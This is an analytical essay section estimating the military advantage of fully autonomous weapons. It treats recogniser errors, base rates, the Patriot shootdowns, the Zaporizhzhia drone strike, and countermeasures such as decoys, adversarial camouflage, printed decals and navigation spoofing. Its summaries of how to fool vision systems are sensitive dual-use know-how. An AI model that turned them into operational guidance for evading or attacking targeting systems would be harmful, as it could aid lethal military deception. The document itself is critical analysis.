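Full autonomy would free operators whose work includes rejecting the puddles, wrecks and tractors that software marks as targets. If nobody does that work, the force will attack some of these objects, and the estimate has to subtract what the force loses through these extra mistakes.

### How a target recogniser fails

A target recogniser is usually a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers show it thousands of pictures in which people have labelled the tanks and lorries, and adjust it until its answers match the labels. In use, the network gives each object a score, such as 0.83 for "tank", and the weapon treats any object that scores above a chosen threshold as a target.

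The network learns whatever patterns separate the labelled pictures, and these may not be the ones its makers intended. If nearly all the tanks in the pictures stood in muddy fields and nearly all the tractors on roads, it may learn to identify tanks by the mud. It will then do well in tests that use similar pictures but badly in a town. It may also fail to recognise a tank with new metal screens welded on until engineers collect fresh pictures and retrain it.

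Bad weather removes the detail that the network relies on. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven, the American targeting software, identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures became public in 2024, and the software has very likely improved since. In the same article, Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is his impression, not a test result, but it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away.

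Rare targets, which are often the ones most worth hitting, are hard to identify for a different reason. A network trained on 20,000 pictures of lorries and 40 of a new missile launcher has had little chance to learn what the launcher looks like from behind or under a net.

Copies of the same program also make the same mistakes. Suppose a force makes 500 attacks a day and 2 per cent of them are wrong. If 500 different people choose the targets and err independently, there will be about ten wrong attacks a day and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose 500 drones run one program with a fault that appears only in a certain light, which occurs one day in 50. They make no wrong attacks on 49 days and 500 on the fiftieth. The average is the same, but the bad day could be a disaster, especially if the drones have no radio, so nobody can call them back. Sending a second drone to confirm the first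 one's choice doesn't help if both run the same software. On the other hand, engineers can correct the whole fleet with one update, which is much faster than retraining 500 officers.

### The base-rate problem

A recogniser can score well in tests and still be wrong in about half its attacks, because most of the objects it scans aren't targets. Suppose drones search an area containing 1,000 objects, mostly cars, tractors and sheds, and only 20 are military. The recogniser finds 90 per cent of the military objects, which is 18, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 980, which is about 20. If the drones attack everything it flags, only 18 of their 38 attacks will be on military objects.

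In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are military, *h* the share of those that the recogniser finds, and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

Share of attacks that are right = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a person checks all 38 objects before the drones attack, and rejects 80 per cent of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the real targets. About 17 real targets and four false ones remain, so about 81 per cent of the attacks are aimed at real targets. The table repeats the calculation for areas with more or fewer military objects.

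| Military objects per 1,000 | Attacks that are right, machine alone | Attacks that are right, with the human check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 30% |
| 20 | 48% | 81% |
| 200 | 92% | 98% |
| 500 | 98% | 99.5% |

The same software performs very badly in a busy district and very well on a road that only soldiers use, so an army can reduce errors a lot by choosing carefully where it switches the weapon on.

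How much the machine's errors reduce military advantage depends on whether the army is short of drones or of time to search. If it has 1,000 one-way drones and 20 of every 1,000 objects are military, the machine alone sends about 480 drones at real targets. With a human check, the figure is about 810, so each drone is roughly 70 per cent more useful. But if the army has more drones than it can use and too little time to search, the check's only effect is that the army misses one real target in twenty.

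In the bottom row of the table, the human check prevents eight wrong attacks but loses 22 or 23 real targets. The army is better off without the check unless a wrong attack does almost three times as much harm as a right one does good. So the strategists' case is strongest on a crowded battlefield with few civilians and few friendly troops.

Engineers can also make a machine more cautious by raising its threshold for flagging a target. Suppose that, in the area with 20 military objects, a stricter setting finds 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.2 per cent of the rest. The drones then attack 14 real targets and two false ones, so 88 per cent of their attacks are right. That is better than the 81 per cent with a human check, though the drones miss three more real targets. A fair comparison should use the autonomous weapon's best threshold. A real recogniser could achieve these results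 only if its scores separated tanks from tractors well enough, and they are likely to be least reliable in unfamiliar scenes.

These figures are invented, and the published ones can't replace them because the calculation needs separate hit and false-alarm rates. A single accuracy figure, such as Maven's 60 per cent, is little help in estimating how many attacks would be correct. A program that never flagged anything in this area would be right about 98 per cent of the objects, but useless. If the 60 per cent were a hit rate and the false-alarm rate stayed at 2 per cent, 38 per cent of the machine's attacks would be correct. With a hit rate of 30 per cent, the share would fall to 23 per cent.

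### When the human check adds little

A person needs time to reject 80 per cent of false alarms. Suppose a tired or hurried officer rejects only 10 per cent of them, along with 1 per cent of the real targets. The share of correct attacks then rises from 48 per cent under full autonomy to just 50 per cent, even though there is formally a human in the loop. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza may have made a similarly small difference.

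People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. If the last 200 suggestions were right, it takes effort to study the next one properly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review" in an interview for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the targeting systems in the Iran war had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

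Even a rested person with plenty of time may add little if they see only what the machine saw. An officer looking at a blurry shape in a box marked "tank" will probably agree that it is a tank. If the label is wrong, a view from another angle or a call to a nearby unit could reveal the mistake, because either could provide information the machine didn't have.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The most thoroughly investigated errors of a largely automatic weapon occurred during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. About 60 Patriot air-defence units protected coalition troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the Patriots' performance against these missiles a substantial success. They fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and destroyed eight and probably the ninth.

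They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had mistaken one for a ballistic missile and the other for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the system's radar in response.

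The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Tornado was shot down. It was returning from a mission over Iraq in the early hours of 23 March, local time, and had just begun to descend towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified objects partly by their flight path, and the descending Tornado matched its description of an anti-radiation missile. That description was very broad because it was based on the many models available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

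Two safeguards then failed. The Tornado carried a device that identifies an aircraft as friendly when a radar queries it, but it had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew didn't know about. The Patriot battery could also have sent a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

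People made that decision, so this was not full autonomy. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider airspace. They had a minute to decide, which is longer than many approvals take, but almost no independent information to go on. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

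The incidents also illustrate the base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during a war in which the Patriots engaged nine missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny failure rate could kill someone. If there were two million observations, a system that made two errors would be right 99.9999 per cent of the time. Yet two of the eleven objects it shot at in the board's account, or 18 per cent, were friendly.

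The board said that the largely automatic design suited a heavy missile attack but poorly suited airspace full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. By then the military had already barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The coalition therefore lost two aircraft and three airmen to the errors, along with some of the speed that automation was supposed to provide. The problem may persist, as Trench Art also mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot shot down the first F-16 Ukraine lost, in August 2024.

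### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the attack, and the Russian news outlets The Insider and Meduza have summarised its findings.

Russian operators had chosen the petrol station before launch and programmed the drone to fly there. On the last stretch, the drone was supposed to choose for itself what to hit, and its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. But it failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded, scattering shrapnel across the area, as CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) describes.

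The drone was one of about six flying together, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from the attacks on the city found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas through which an operator could have controlled the drones. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that hit the city was not encrypted. Specialists could therefore see the stored terrain pictures it used to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object it was trained to attack.

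The code is the strongest evidence, since missing antennas alone don't prove that a drone chose its own target. But it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an obvious interest in the story. Meduza notes that the article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, though reporters saw and photographed two others. Still, the findings fit together well, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

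It's hard to say how much full autonomy was to blame. The drone failed at steering, so its recogniser may have worked perfectly. A pilot with a live picture might have flown round the building or called off the attack, but a drone that a human had locked on to a propane tank could have hit the same wall. If the drone had succeeded, it would have blown up a propane tank at a petrol station in a city, which might have killed more people. The humans had already chosen a civilian site, which left the machine little to decide. It was still fully autonomous under the American definition if, as seems likely, nobody had selected the particular tank.

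In an earlier case, the machines had more freedom. Bondar describes a report from May 2025 in which seven V2Us, the Russian drones that later flew without any radio, left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. The V2U's software reportedly recognises vehicles and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, and doesn't classify what they are. If the report is accurate, this is much closer to the failure in the base-rate example, and a person watching the video could have prevented it. But Bondar called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, so the evidence of deaths in the earlier incident is presumably weaker.

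### The reply that humans err too

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply, correctly, that humans also kill the wrong people, sometimes in large numbers. They usually cite two American disasters.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. The US Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

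Unlike the Patriot crew, who trusted a computer that was wrong, the *Vincennes* crew misread correct information from theirs. Aegis in automatic mode would have spared the airliner only if the crew's preset firing conditions excluded a climbing aircraft on a civilian route. The case is a better argument for software that warns a captain when a report contradicts the radar than for full autonomy.

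The other case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. The missile was a Tomahawk, and according to Just Security, only the United States is known to have used Tomahawks in the war. A preliminary American inquiry reportedly found that American forces were likely responsible.

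Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI. The compound was on a target list that analysts had built over decades, and they had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures. Even an internet search could have revealed the school. Albergotti argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because it can compare far more images and documents than people can.

Later reports suggest a more complicated story. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the site several times afterwards without correcting the entry. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored built-in warnings to recheck old intelligence, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings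 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reported in July. American officials cited in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report, said some Central Command staff had also expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also cites cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

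There is still no official explanation. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the November elections. So nobody outside the inquiry can say how much stale data, haste and misplaced trust in software each contributed to the failure.

On any of these accounts, the human check at Minab did nothing to protect the school. But a fully autonomous missile using the same outdated database entry would have hit it too. An automatic comparison of old and new pictures might have saved the children, and a force can add that comparison without giving up human approval. The best human-choice system would have people and software check each other.

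Individual disasters can't show which system makes fewer mistakes. Albergotti compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but, in his view, far fewer than people do. Car companies can count crashes per million miles, but armies don't publish how many attacks per thousand are mistaken, either for autonomous weapons or for weapons whose targets people choose in the same conditions. Frank Kendall argues that AI should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person. Testing whether it does requires comparing those error rates, and the person must be using the same AI rather than deciding alone.

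### Who pays for the mistakes

A mistaken attack can waste a weapon, hit the attacker's own troops or kill civilians. Wasted weapons and friendly losses directly reduce military advantage because they leave the force with less to fight with. Civilian deaths are the worst consequence of these errors, but they don't directly reduce military advantage, so an estimate of that advantage must leave them out or count them separately.

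In the area with 20 military objects, the machine alone makes about 20 wrong attacks and the checked system makes four. Suppose one wrong attack in 20 hits a friendly vehicle, one in four hits a civilian car, and the rest hit sheds and wrecks.

| Result | Machine alone | With the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets attacked | 18 | 17 |
| Drones wasted | 20 | 4 |
| Friendly vehicles hit | 1 | 0.2 |
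| Civilian cars hit | 5 | 1 |

A commander who looks only at the first row will prefer the machine. If drones cost $1,000 each and destroying an enemy lorry is worth $100,000 to the army, the 16 extra wasted drones cost $16,000, while the one extra lorry is worth up to $100,000. But losing an average of 0.8 friendly lorries, at $100,000 each, costs another $80,000, which makes the two choices roughly equal. If the friendly lorry might have soldiers in it, the human check is clearly better. This calculation assigns no cost to the four extra civilian cars.

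Whether forces will accept machine errors probably depends a lot on whom the errors harm. Friendly aircraft filled the sky over Iraq, so the Patriot's mistakes harmed the side using it, and that side quickly restricted the automatic modes. A drone 50 kilometres behind enemy lines is unlikely to find friendly troops. Its mistakes mostly lose the user a cheap drone and kill civilians. At Zaporizhzhia, Russia lost a drone with a computer worth a few hundred dollars. Bondar found that Russia kept developing and deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties.

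Civilian deaths can still harm the attacker indirectly. Under a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the people killed on Flight 655. After Minab, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the military had used AI and whether it would investigate the attack as a war crime. Allies may refuse to share bases or intelligence, and survivors may join the other side. But these consequences come late and depend on courts, voters and journalists who can find out what happened. A government that has little to fear from any of them will subtract less for the same errors, and so will see a bigger advantage in using the weapon.

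## Allowing for countermeasures and imitation

Recognition errors can happen by accident, but an enemy who has studied the software can also cause them on purpose. The enemy can also build the same weapon. Both responses shrink the gain from full autonomy, so an estimate of that gain has to account for how soon the enemy makes them.

Many countermeasures work equally well against drones whose targets a person chose, so they don't reduce the marginal advantage. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported the first confirmed shoot-down of an autonomous Molniya on 9 July, three days after the Zaporizhzhia strike. Gunfire would have stopped a piloted Molniya as well.

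### Decoys

Decoys have the best combat record of any deception, though mostly against people. In 2022 Ukraine set out wooden copies of missile systems. Russian drones sent the copies' positions to warships, which fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them within a few weeks, according to Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones*. People were still falling for decoys in January 2026, when a drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, hit a fake F-16 about 200 kilometres behind the front, according to Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026).

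CSIS found that recognition software can detect some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, because it isn't affected by fatigue and picks up small differences. Better sensors also help. For example, the thermal camera on Skydio's X10D, an American reconnaissance drone, can show whether a vehicle has run recently. But the same report warns that inflatable tanks and false artillery confuse algorithms as well as operators. Both findings can be true if the software catches some decoys and misses others. Like CSIS's hit rates, these findings come partly from companies that sell such software.

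Even if the software spots decoys better than people do, the human-choice system can use the same software, so full autonomy has an advantage only if operators often overrule correct warnings.

Decoy makers are also improving their products. Euromaidan Press (2025), citing The Times, reports that Britain sends Ukraine as many as 30 decoys with each real vehicle, and that they look real from as close as 25 metres. Some decoys for the Raven air-defence system give off heat to fool thermal cameras. If 30 decoys surround one real gun and the software can't tell them apart, only one attack in 31 hits the gun. Suppose better software rejects 80 per cent of the decoys, and a person who also checks radio intercepts raises that to 95 per cent. If the real gun is never rejected, the software alone needs seven attacks per real gun, and the software with a person needs two and a half.

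Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that weapons with automatic recognition increase the need for "good enough" decoys. A fake gun only has to score above the software's recognition threshold as a cheap camera flies past.

By November 2024, more than half of the drones Russia sent at Ukraine were unarmed decoys that looked the same as armed drones on radar, according to ABC News' *Operation False Target*. An autonomous interceptor that chased every radar blip would often be wasted on a foam decoy, but so would one flown by a pilot who couldn't see the difference in time.

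### Paint and printed patterns

Striped lorries are the clearest attempt to fool a machine in a way that would not fool a person. Ukraine began using the Hornet drone against Russian supply routes in spring 2026, and by late May Russian lorries were appearing in black-and-white stripes. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) quotes Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, as saying that the stripes make a lorry look unlike the pictures the software was trained on. A person would still see a lorry with strange paint, and might well guess it was military.

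Nobody has shown that the zebra stripes on Russian trucks work in combat. A France 24 report, reposted as Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), quotes a Russian blogger who doubted that they would affect modern algorithms. Thermal cameras also detect engine heat regardless of the paint. The report describes a similar attempt in 2023, when Russia laid tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Her statement doesn't prove that the tyres saved a bomber.

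If stripes do hide a lorry from the software, they could also make the human-choice system less effective. An operator who waits for the software to draw a box round each lorry will miss the striped one. The human-choice system keeps its advantage only if someone also watches the raw video.

Researchers have tried computer-designed patterns as well as stripes. Typically, a program makes small changes to the colours, measures how much each change lowers the recogniser's score for "vehicle", and repeats this thousands of times. The results can look impressive on a screen. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) repainted vehicles in photographs so that they still looked natural to people. This cut a standard measure of detection accuracy by more than 38 per cent. They call the results on physical objects promising.

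Printed patterns do worse. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) stuck a printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to flying at 21 to 49 metres. The decal did not hide the vehicle in any of the 21 trials. The true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent, since a decal with that rate would fail 21 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

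Their simulations suggest that distance is a large part of the problem. Against another recogniser, the simulated decal succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but only 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres, where the camera can't pick up fine detail. The camera on a drone that locks on from a kilometre away would presumably pick up even less of the pattern.

Other physical tests have had mixed results. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) ran its "real-world" tests on 1:24 scale models of an Audi. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patches on and near real cars fooled an overhead detector, and another that found such attacks much harder than previous work suggested.

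In the most successful physical test, *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a patterned umbrella against drones that follow a person by keeping the box drawn around that person the same size in the camera image. The pattern made the software shrink the box, so the drone flew closer until it crashed or someone could catch it with a net gun. The attack worked every time when the researchers knew the tracking software, and it also worked on three commercial drones whose software they hadn't seen.

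The umbrella is a much weaker defence against a weapon. The researchers mainly studied drones tracking people from within 20 metres, and pulling a drone closer is dangerous if it carries explosives. Tracking software also steers drones whose target a human has chosen, so a pattern that defeats it would hurt these drones as well as fully autonomous ones.

### Smoke, lasers and false positions

Smoke hides a vehicle from an ordinary camera, and a laser can flood the camera's sensor with light. Armies have used smoke in combat for more than a century, but there is much less public evidence on the use of lasers against drones. Both blind the operator as well as the software, so they do little to reduce the advantage that full autonomy adds.

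Militaries also regularly use false navigation signals. A transmitter imitates navigation satellites so that the drone's receiver calculates the wrong position. CSIS reports that both sides in Ukraine do this. Any drone that relies on satellites can get lost, but a fully autonomous one may be more dangerous when it does. If its commander has told it to attack any lorry inside a certain area, a false signal could make it search a nearby town instead. An operator watching the video might see the houses and realise that the drone was in the wrong place.

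### Until someone retrains it

Once a drone crew realises that the striped vehicles are lorries, it can warn every other crew by radio that evening, but copies of a program keep making the same mistake until someone retrains it. An enemy who captures a working drone can also test thousands of paint schemes on its recogniser in a workshop and use the best one in battle. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that the recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia drone was readable, so Ukraine may have had this opportunity.

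Engineers can't start retraining until they notice the failure and collect new pictures. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) quotes Humphreys as saying that retraining for striped lorries would take thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the paint and start the cycle again.

The clearest figure for retraining time in Ukraine comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. According to CSIS, Zvook needs about a week to record enough of a new drone's sound to train its software, and the company then updates all the sensors remotely. CSIS gives no comparable figure for images, but says Ukrainian developers favour small models because they can retrain them quickly. Retraining on images probably takes longer than on sounds, since a lorry looks different from different angles and in different light.

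Even a short delay in retraining can lose a force many hits. Suppose a force launches 100 autonomous drones a day and 50 hit, until the enemy paints stripes on its lorries and only 20 do. The force loses 210 hits if retraining takes a week, and 1,680 if it takes eight weeks. A force whose operators choose the targets might lose hits for only a day or two, if the operators recognise the striped lorries themselves.

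Full autonomy can also slow the retraining. A drone with no radio, such as the later V2Us, sends back no video, so its makers may not find out that it flew past a striped lorry. A piloted drone's video shows the lorry and can be used as training data. A force that relies on drones without radios may therefore need some piloted ones to keep its software current.

Using many different programs limits the damage from any one trick, because paint that fools one program may not fool another. Ukraine has more than 70 AI and computer vision systems at the front, according to *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) in The Strategist, an Australian think tank's publication. But having more programs means more retraining, which can cause new errors. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, told France 24 that software trained too heavily on one pattern might start flagging similar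 designs, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

### Copying the weapon

The parts for an autonomous drone are easy to buy. Russia's V2U and Molniya drones have carried Nvidia computers, and Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported a Ukrainian general's claim in 2025 that a new version of the Shahed also carried one. The Jetson Orin is a small commercial module for running AI on devices such as robots. Western export controls have evidently not kept it out of Russian weapons.

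Much of the software is free. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers build on open-source vision models, and that one company, ZIR System, trained its recogniser on open-source data and uses a free autopilot called ArduPilot. Russian developers can download the same models, data and autopilot. They don't have access to Ukraine's large collection of labelled battlefield video, but they can film their own at the front.

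According to CSIS, an enemy can copy a drone's hardware "in a matter of weeks", while encryption makes the software much harder to copy. The VGI-9 guidance system also needs a PIN code before each mission, which makes a captured drone less useful. But encryption can't stop a rival from writing its own program. The Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, cited in The Strategist, says that new Russian Geran and Molniya drones recognise targets on board and steer themselves on the final approach, and that Russia already uses them extensively.

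The step from human choice to full autonomy is probably even easier to copy. A rival with a good human-choice drone already has the camera, computer, recogniser and guidance software. It may only need to remove the approval step, which it could do within days if its recogniser is reliable enough. A lead in full autonomy would then last mainly because the rival chose not to adopt it.

### Averaging a shrinking gain

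There is no good measurement of how long such a lead lasts. The stripes appeared within about three months of the Hornet, though their effect is unknown. Euromaidan Press wrote in a headline that Ukraine's AI drones had 18 months to outpace Russia. The Strategist wrote in August 2026 that Ukraine still had an edge "for now".

To see why the duration matters, suppose full autonomy initially lets a force destroy 50 per cent more targets, and the gain halves every three months as the enemy adapts.

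| Months | Gain |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | 50% |
| 4–6 | 25% |
| 7–9 | 12.5% |
| 10–12 | 6.25% |
| Average over the year | about 23% |

The table assumes that the gain halves all at once at the end of each quarter. If it shrinks steadily from the first day at the same rate, the average is only about 17 per cent. If it halves at the end of every month, the average is about 8 per cent.

If deceptive new paint cancels the whole 50 per cent gain for one month in every three, and retraining then restores it, the gain averages 33 per cent while the cycle continues. Once a rival has copied the weapon, retraining can't restore the lead. But a country that then gave up its own autonomous weapons could fall behind, so they may remain valuable even when they no longer give anyone an advantage.

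### First battles and long wars

The yearly average is the wrong figure for a war that a single battle might decide. In the first two weeks, the force in the table has the full 50 per cent advantage, which under Lanchester's square law would let it match an enemy with 22 per cent more units. By the last quarter, it could match an enemy with only 3 per cent more. But any ships or air defences it destroyed in those first two weeks would stay destroyed after the enemy had adapted.

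In a recent exercise, Ukrainian drone crews "destroyed" an American armoured brigade's equipment so fast that the organisers had to put it back into the fight, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare*. In a real war, the brigade would have lost that equipment. The result doesn't measure full autonomy.

However, an enemy can prepare for the first battle too. It can keep its paint and decoys in storage until the war starts, so that the software first encounters them in that battle. Armies are already planning for deception. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in October that the US Army's new concept makes deception a primary task for uncrewed systems. If there is a 40 per cent chance that such a surprise cancels the gain, the expected gain in the first battle falls from 50 to 30 per cent. It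 falls further if the drones attack decoys that a person would have rejected.

In a long war, an early lead matters less than how fast each side updates its software and replaces its losses. A force that keeps human choice can do both just as quickly. By August 2026 Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had lasted about four and a half years, so a six-week lead would have covered less than 3 per cent of that time.

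## Checking whether commanders will rely on it

A drone that stays in its crate destroys nothing. If full autonomy would add 30 per cent to what a force achieves, but commanders use it on only a third of the suitable occasions, it adds 10 per cent overall:

Gain after disuse = gain when used × share of suitable occasions on which commanders use it

The 30 per cent should already allow for errors and countermeasures. No army has published how often its commanders leave an autonomous weapon switched off. Analysts therefore have to guess this from surveys, experiments and what armies have done in recent wars.

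### Surveys of officers

Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) describes the survey that comes closest to testing whether commanders would rely on full autonomy. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals, read nine short scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. The details varied at random, including how precise the technology was, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

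The officers' trust averaged 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous and 0.68 when people and the machine shared control. Those scores are about 3.4 and 3.7 on the original scale, where 3 is neutral, so on average the officers didn't distrust even full autonomy. Trust was lower still when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. The officers also preferred shared control to fully manual control, which suggests they didn't simply want as much human involvement as possible.

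The officers cared more about what the weapon did than about who controlled it. Trust fell by 0.31 when civilian deaths went from the lowest level to the highest, over three times the drop from full autonomy. Raising precision from moderate to maximum increased trust by 0.11, roughly enough to offset the drop from full autonomy. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Good test results might therefore remove much of this distrust.

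The sample was small. *Trust but Verify*, Modern War Institute's shorter account of the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and says they don't represent the US military as a whole. The officers were also rating hypothetical weapons in a classroom, where they were in no danger. A score of 0.59 doesn't mean they would use the weapon 59 per cent of the time. Some might use it whatever score they gave it, since Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve AI weapons they don't trust.

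Younger people may be more willing to rely on it. Nearly 500 American officer cadets took a similar survey in November 2023 and trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They would also accept less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed a lot to the mission.

Opinion may also be shifting among officers in Finland, which borders a likely enemy. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on the country's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. Many insisted that a human must stay responsible for lethal force. But by autumn 2025 most respondents favoured using AI as widely as possible, arguing that limits would only give the adversary an advantage.

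In Lushenko's survey, by contrast, trust did not depend on whether China or Russia also had the technology. The two results are compatible, because an officer can distrust a weapon and still want it if the enemy has one. The Finnish questions covered military AI in general, though, so they are weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

### Why commanders object

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a former commander's view. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

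Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it. A machine can't do that, and few officers want to answer for a choice they didn't make. Turunen and Keinonen reply that a commander still decides whether to use an autonomous weapon. That is true, but officers will accept the responsibility more readily if they can predict what the weapon will do. An artillery officer can answer for a shell because they know roughly where it will land. Taking responsibility for a drone strike is closer to betting if the commander has no idea which of forty vehicles the drone will pick.

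Ramos also argues that software calculates probabilities but can't judge a situation. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he doesn't think more data or computing power will let a machine tell which. His own story doesn't support this claim very well. An experienced human with good information got the decision wrong, and Ramos accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the sensor feeds might have helped. The story is a good argument for giving the person better software, but it isn't evidence that a machine alone would have done worse.

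Another objection is that an autonomous weapon can wreck the commander's own plan. Suppose a general is sparing an enemy headquarters because intelligence staff are listening to its radios. A drone programmed to attack any command vehicle in the area will destroy the headquarters unless somebody remembered to exclude it before launch. The general could tell a human operator to hold fire, but can't call off a drone that has no radio.

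Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in well-organised airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. Commanders' distrust will probably reduce the gain from autonomy much less there than in street fighting.

### Trusting the machine too much

Commanders may also trust an autonomous weapon too much and, through automation bias (accepting a machine's output unchecked), use it where it works badly. Suppose the weapon does 30 per cent better than human choice on half of all missions and 20 per cent worse on the other half. A commander who always knew which missions suited it would gain 15 per cent overall. One who used it on every mission would gain only 5 per cent, the same as a distrustful commander who used it on a third of the suitable missions and no others.

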